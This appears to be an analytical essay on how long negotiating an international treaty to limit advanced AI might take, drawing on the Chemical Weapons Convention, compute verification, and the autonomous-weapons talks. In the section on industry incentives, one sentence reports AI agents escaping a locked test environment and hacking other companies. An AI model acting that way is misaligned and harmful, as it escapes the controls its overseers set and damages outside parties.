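Serious talks did not look close in the summer of 2026. Lewis wrote that August that there was little interest in formal agreements and that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. In Lewis's account, a generation of arms agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis because leaders on both sides had come to fear the same thing. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. This is a problem for a treaty meant to prevent a crisis, because if it takes a disaster to alarm governments, the four years would start only once AI was already dangerous.

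### When advanced AI might arrive

Some of the people building artificial general intelligence (AGI) expect it soon. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another founder, provisionally estimated a 65 per cent chance that "Minimal AGI", a lower bar, will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

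A more sceptical forecast comes from a 2023 review of the literature on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It gave a median date of 2045, with a 10 per cent chance of arrival before 2025 and a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2070. The review predates three years of very fast progress, so its median now looks late. But Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) offers newer evidence for caution. It describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Newer models did better, although they already knew of the method, and research is only one of the things transformative AI would have to do.

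These dates only approximate the deadline for a treaty. Governments might lose the ability to control the technology before AGI arrives, for instance if dangerous models spread widely, or they might keep it for some years afterwards. A follow-up to Guest's forecast put the chance of having enough time to implement the agreement at 40 per cent or more. It adopted Guest's four years, although its author had first guessed one or two, and allowed another six to twelve months to get oversight working. The estimate relied on the review with the 2045 median and on explicit doubt about short timelines, so someone who accepts Hassabis's dates should put the chance well below 40 per cent.

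If a clock started in December 2026, the different lengths would give these dates:

| Length | Where it comes from | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Fast end of Guest's range | December 2028 |
| 4 years | Guest's central estimate | December 2030 |
| 8 years | Slow end of Guest's range; also the CWC from its 1984 mandate to the agreed text | Late 2034 |
| 12 years 5 months | CWC from its first working group to the agreed text | May 2039 |
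| 24 years | CWC from agenda item to the agreed text | December 2050 |

If AGI arrives between late 2028 and late 2029, as Hassabis forecasts, every count of how long the CWC took is far too long for an AI treaty. So is Guest's central estimate, which does not depend on the CWC in particular. If dangerous AI does not arrive until 2045, the 8-year and 12-year counts leave time to spare, but the 24-year count does not. The choice of count matters only to someone who expects dangerous AI between the mid-2030s and 2050. For anyone who expects it sooner, the pessimism rests mostly on the forecast itself.

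Even the 8-year row underestimates how long an AI treaty would take at the CWC's pace, because the 8 years start from a mandate to negotiate, and the United States and China have no such mandate for AI.

### An illustration with Guest's range

Guest's range also implies a rough probability of signing in time. Guest treated the possible lengths as roughly lognormal, a skewed distribution in which a treaty is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than double it. With a median of four years and a 90 per cent chance of falling between two and eight, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the length is ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42. Three years is then (ln 4 − ln 3) ÷ 0.42, or about 0.68, standard deviations below the median. This gives about a 25 per cent chance of a signature within three years of alarm and a 5 per cent chance within two.

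That assumes serious talks take place. Multiplying by Guest's 40 per cent chance of such talks lowers the three-year figure to about 10 per cent. These are one person's estimates from 2023, and they cover only the time up to signature. Guest gave a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it. If an AI treaty took as long as the CWC to go from signature to entry into force, Guest's four years would roughly double.

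The same arithmetic gives some support for starting early. If work before the alarm cut the median time to signature from four years to three, the chance of a signature within three years would rise from 25 to 50 per cent, or from 10 to 20 per cent allowing for the possibility that talks never begin.

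## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The pessimistic argument depends on an AI treaty being about as hard to negotiate as the CWC. The CWC was hard mainly because of intrusive inspection, a private industry with peaceful uses for the same materials, the number of states negotiating, the consensus rule, and the rivalry between the two main powers. An AI treaty could start with fewer states and avoid the consensus rule. The AI industry would probably be a harder problem than the chemical industry was, while inspection and rivalry could be either easier or harder to deal with than they were for the CWC.

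### Inspecting computing power

The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a chemical plant that could switch to making weapons. Aaron Scher points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Scher also thinks that about three factories make the central component of nearly all such chips, and that inspectors there could record every chip that leaves. Smaller data centres would be much harder to find.

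Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips are doing, and owners will not want them to see code or data. Cryptography can in principle prove what a chip has computed without revealing the code or data. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which it took 803 seconds to produce one such proof for a single run of a fairly small language model. Scher describes cruder methods, such as repeating a sample of the work elsewhere, or limiting the data that groups of chips can exchange so that they can run models for users but can't easily train a large model together.

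Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the problems of secrecy and cost in AI would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed. Almost every country has agreed to reveal where its nuclear energy sites are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept their nuclear weapon bases. Baker's conclusion covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and he expects states to accept less costly verification for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.

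The chemical negotiators hardly had to deal with rapid technical change. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the CWC's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have not changed much, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Rapid change can make a treaty's limits outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's 2025 proposal, would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years (log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2) and would no longer require approval.

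MIRI therefore also wants to ban the research that drives this trend. Inspectors would check the ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, which Scher calls one of the plan's weak points. So AI is probably easier to inspect than chemicals were as long as dangerous systems need huge data centres, and harder after that.

The CWC's negotiators argued for a long time over challenge inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that nobody has ever conducted one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to demand such inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. They propose that unusual patterns in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This might spare AI negotiators the same long argument, but Washington and Beijing would have to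 accept inspections that neither could stop by political pressure, which may be no easier to negotiate.

### An industry that sells the restricted product

Chemical companies supported the CWC partly because it took little business away from them and let them keep making fertiliser, plastics and ink. A limit on advanced AI, by contrast, would restrict the main product of the companies it covers. Scher compares the market for ozone-depleting chemicals, about $10 billion when governments restricted them in the 1980s, with the chipmaker Nvidia's $4 trillion stock market value in 2025. Sales and share values are different measures, but the gap is very large.

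*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, separates two features of a technology that matter for negotiations: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to see more when the uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to include valuable secrets when the technology is widespread. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, applies this to biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and says that advanced computing "sits uneasily between the cases". Inspectors can easily recognise a large cluster of chips, but they can't easily tell what it is used for.

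*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the CWC is a good model even where harmful and legitimate uses are hard to tell apart. The model works for chemical weapons ingredients because inspectors can compare the quantity a plant holds with the use it declares. With AI, inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. Limiting the size of training runs avoids the need to judge their purpose, but it also stops useful models, which gives companies more reason to resist.

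Concerns about trade secrets have already led the United States to reject one verification proposal, for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*. Unlike armies, AI companies may also move to places with weaker rules, a risk that Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues point out in *Signed but Not Sealed*. Inspectors would be hard to recruit too, because those at the chemical and nuclear agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

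In one respect, AI companies have more reason to want a treaty than chemical companies did. Each may prefer that everyone slow down but lose out by slowing down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". That is far from accepting inspectors, but the industry will not necessarily oppose a treaty.

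### Few leading states, and close rivals

The United States and China do most of the world's advanced AI development, so the two governments could begin negotiations on their own. MIRI estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Other states would eventually have to join the treaty, but they need not all help write it. James Lewis warns that Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to take part anyway. Talks between only two governments can also be slow, as the superpowers' private talks on chemical weapons showed.

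The rivalry is harder to compare. By the 1980s governments agreed that nerve gas was dangerous, but they still disagree about the danger from AI. Lewis thinks China believes it can manage the risk without pausing, and that it might enter talks mainly to slow the Americans down. In earlier talks on conventional arms, China deliberately proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

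Scher argues that the incentives differ from those of the nuclear arms race, because a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them too and so give them no advantage. If leaders came to believe this, they could have a reason for restraint that does not depend on trusting the other side. Governments never had as strong a reason of this kind to give up chemical weapons. But a government that expects to keep control of a superintelligence would not have this reason for restraint.

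Restraint is also riskier when countries are close in ability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's models are about seven months behind, according to the figure used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, so China's access to chips would affect how much inspection the United States demanded.

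### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments do not have to negotiate about AI by consensus, and the talks on autonomous weapons illustrate why they might not want to. Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human control. In 2013, states agreed to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has five protocols on particular weapons and works by consensus.

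A review conference set up a formal group of government experts in December 2016 (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). In July 2022 Ray Acheson, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, wrote that most delegations had supported the main elements of that year's draft report, but that the version they adopted was "hollowed out". In *Road to nowhere* (2022), Acheson called the group's work void of meaningful conclusions. The parties then asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether it would be legally binding. The group's chairman told a United Nations committee that the experts had adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

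The next review conference met that November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. At first, a clear majority backed talks on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it done in one year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the important parts in square brackets. The proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and finally an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate". By half past three on Saturday morning, the text said "elaborate" instead, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The text kept the two-year deadline but no longer included a commitment to binding rules.

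Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the chairman, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that had wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Løvold considers it a failure and says states serious about the problem will have to go elsewhere. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it "an empty agreement".

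The experts have made some progress, moving from listing elements to developing an instrument with a deadline. But the United States and Russia can still veto the binding rules that around 100 countries wanted. The CWC's negotiators also worked for years under a weak mandate, and finished once the main powers wanted a treaty. The American and Russian positions therefore probably matter more than the choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate", and neither government seems to want binding rules.

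These talks may still be a poor guide to a treaty on AI development. They deal with weapons that armies already use and value, in Ukraine and elsewhere. Developers can build these weapons on civilian hardware, which would give inspectors much less to look for than a giant data centre would. An autonomous weapon also threatens mainly the enemy, whereas an AI system that escaped control would threaten its owner as well. And the United States and China could agree to limit training without Russia's consent. These differences suggest that a development treaty would be easier to reach, but limiting training would cost AI companies far more than a ban on certain weapons, which could make it harder.

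### Ways to shorten the talks

Lewis's answer is to keep the group small. That would save time on inspection arrangements as well as on bargaining. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Two states can inspect each other without first building an organisation like the OPCW. But the states left out would be free to continue, and would have no say in rules they were later pressed to accept. Lewis would also bar company leaders from taking part as equals, for fear that talks would turn into seminars. That may be a mistake if it means consulting them late, which Moss gave as one cause of the CWC's slowness.

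Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often prefer to negotiate without the states that object. In 2007 a group of governments, frustrated by vetoes in the same Geneva forum, started the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Tefera and colleagues identify four differences from the Geneva talks: states committed to the goal before they began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups. The resulting convention opened for signature in December 2008, and Tefera and colleagues count 111 signatories.

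The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used these weapons in their war. The convention may still have made using them more damaging to a country's reputation. A similar treaty on AI training would do much less, because most of the dangerous training would happen in the countries most likely to stay out. Even if a hundred other governments promised not to build superintelligence, that might not delay it.

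A fixed expiry date would keep the main powers in the treaty and commit them to less. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on many subjects, the bargaining phase was twice as long for agreements without an expiry date as for short-term agreements with one. The paper's explanation is that governments bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. Some of the difference may arise because governments choose short terms for easier subjects, so an expiry date might not halve the negotiating time for an AI treaty. The obvious drawback is that the treaty would be less durable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that companies confident of the end date could spend the last months preparing to race, and that everyone with an interest in the renewal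 decision would know when to lobby.

Governments could also begin with an informal agreement to avoid the kind of ratification delay that held up the CWC. In the United States, ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided that vote because negotiators designed it as a political agreement. It took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Voluntary promises by AI companies are an even weaker precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found average compliance of 53 per cent with companies' commitments to the White House.

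The fastest treaty might be one without verification, like the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into those with independent verification, self-reporting, consultation, or no oversight at all. The group with no oversight was the largest, at nearly 40 per cent. Leaving out verification would probably not help with ratification, though. *Signed but Not Sealed* used the same database and found no significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of its signatories that failed to ratify. If anything, that share was slightly lower for treaties with more mechanisms. The database includes only concluded agreements, so it can't show how many others failed because of disputes over inspection.

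### Preparing verification before governments want a treaty

Working on verification early requires giving up less than the other methods do. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

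Some of this work cannot be rushed later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that testing takes substantial time, and that a programme begun only after a disaster might not have enough. The paper also suggests that good verification could encourage governments to reach an agreement. Baker recommends developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited verification system that governments could expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. For instance, the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

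The history of the CWC suggests a limit to what preparation could achieve. Most of the delay was political, and governments that didn't want to decide could leave finished work unused. Preparation would help most if the political change came suddenly. Without it, specialists might spend years designing inspections that leaders were already willing to accept.

### What the draft agreements propose

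Recent proposals combine several of these methods. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, is mainly about how an agreement should end.

| Proposal | First members | Verification and enforcement | End |
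|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Inspectors track chips and monitor their use; members may use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly after decades |
| Finke's recommendation | NATO members and China | No state can switch off another's chips, so reputation is the main reason to comply | A fixed period, after which conditions set by a new organisation apply; early withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances |
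| Plan A, as Gan describes it | The United States and China | States declare their computing power; inspectors count chips and audit data centres; research is transparent | Restart in 2040 |

None of these plans needs dozens of ratifications before it can start, as the CWC did. MIRI's agreement would take effect in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter limits as political support grew. This lets governments act sooner, but AI companies could keep training stronger models during the early stages. Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, which is too long if the shorter forecasts for advanced AI are right.

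Finke suggests a four-month notice period for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, and would give the remaining members little time to persuade a rival to stay.

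Gan's model gives a further reason to doubt that a long pause would hold. Countries keep adding chips during the pause, so one that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving its rival less time to respond. Inspectors then have to watch more closely, until monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. All three limits are shorter than Plan A's 60-month pause.

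These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an imagined scenario, and an agreement that also limited new chips would presumably last longer. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets to foreign inspectors, which did much to delay the CWC after 1987.
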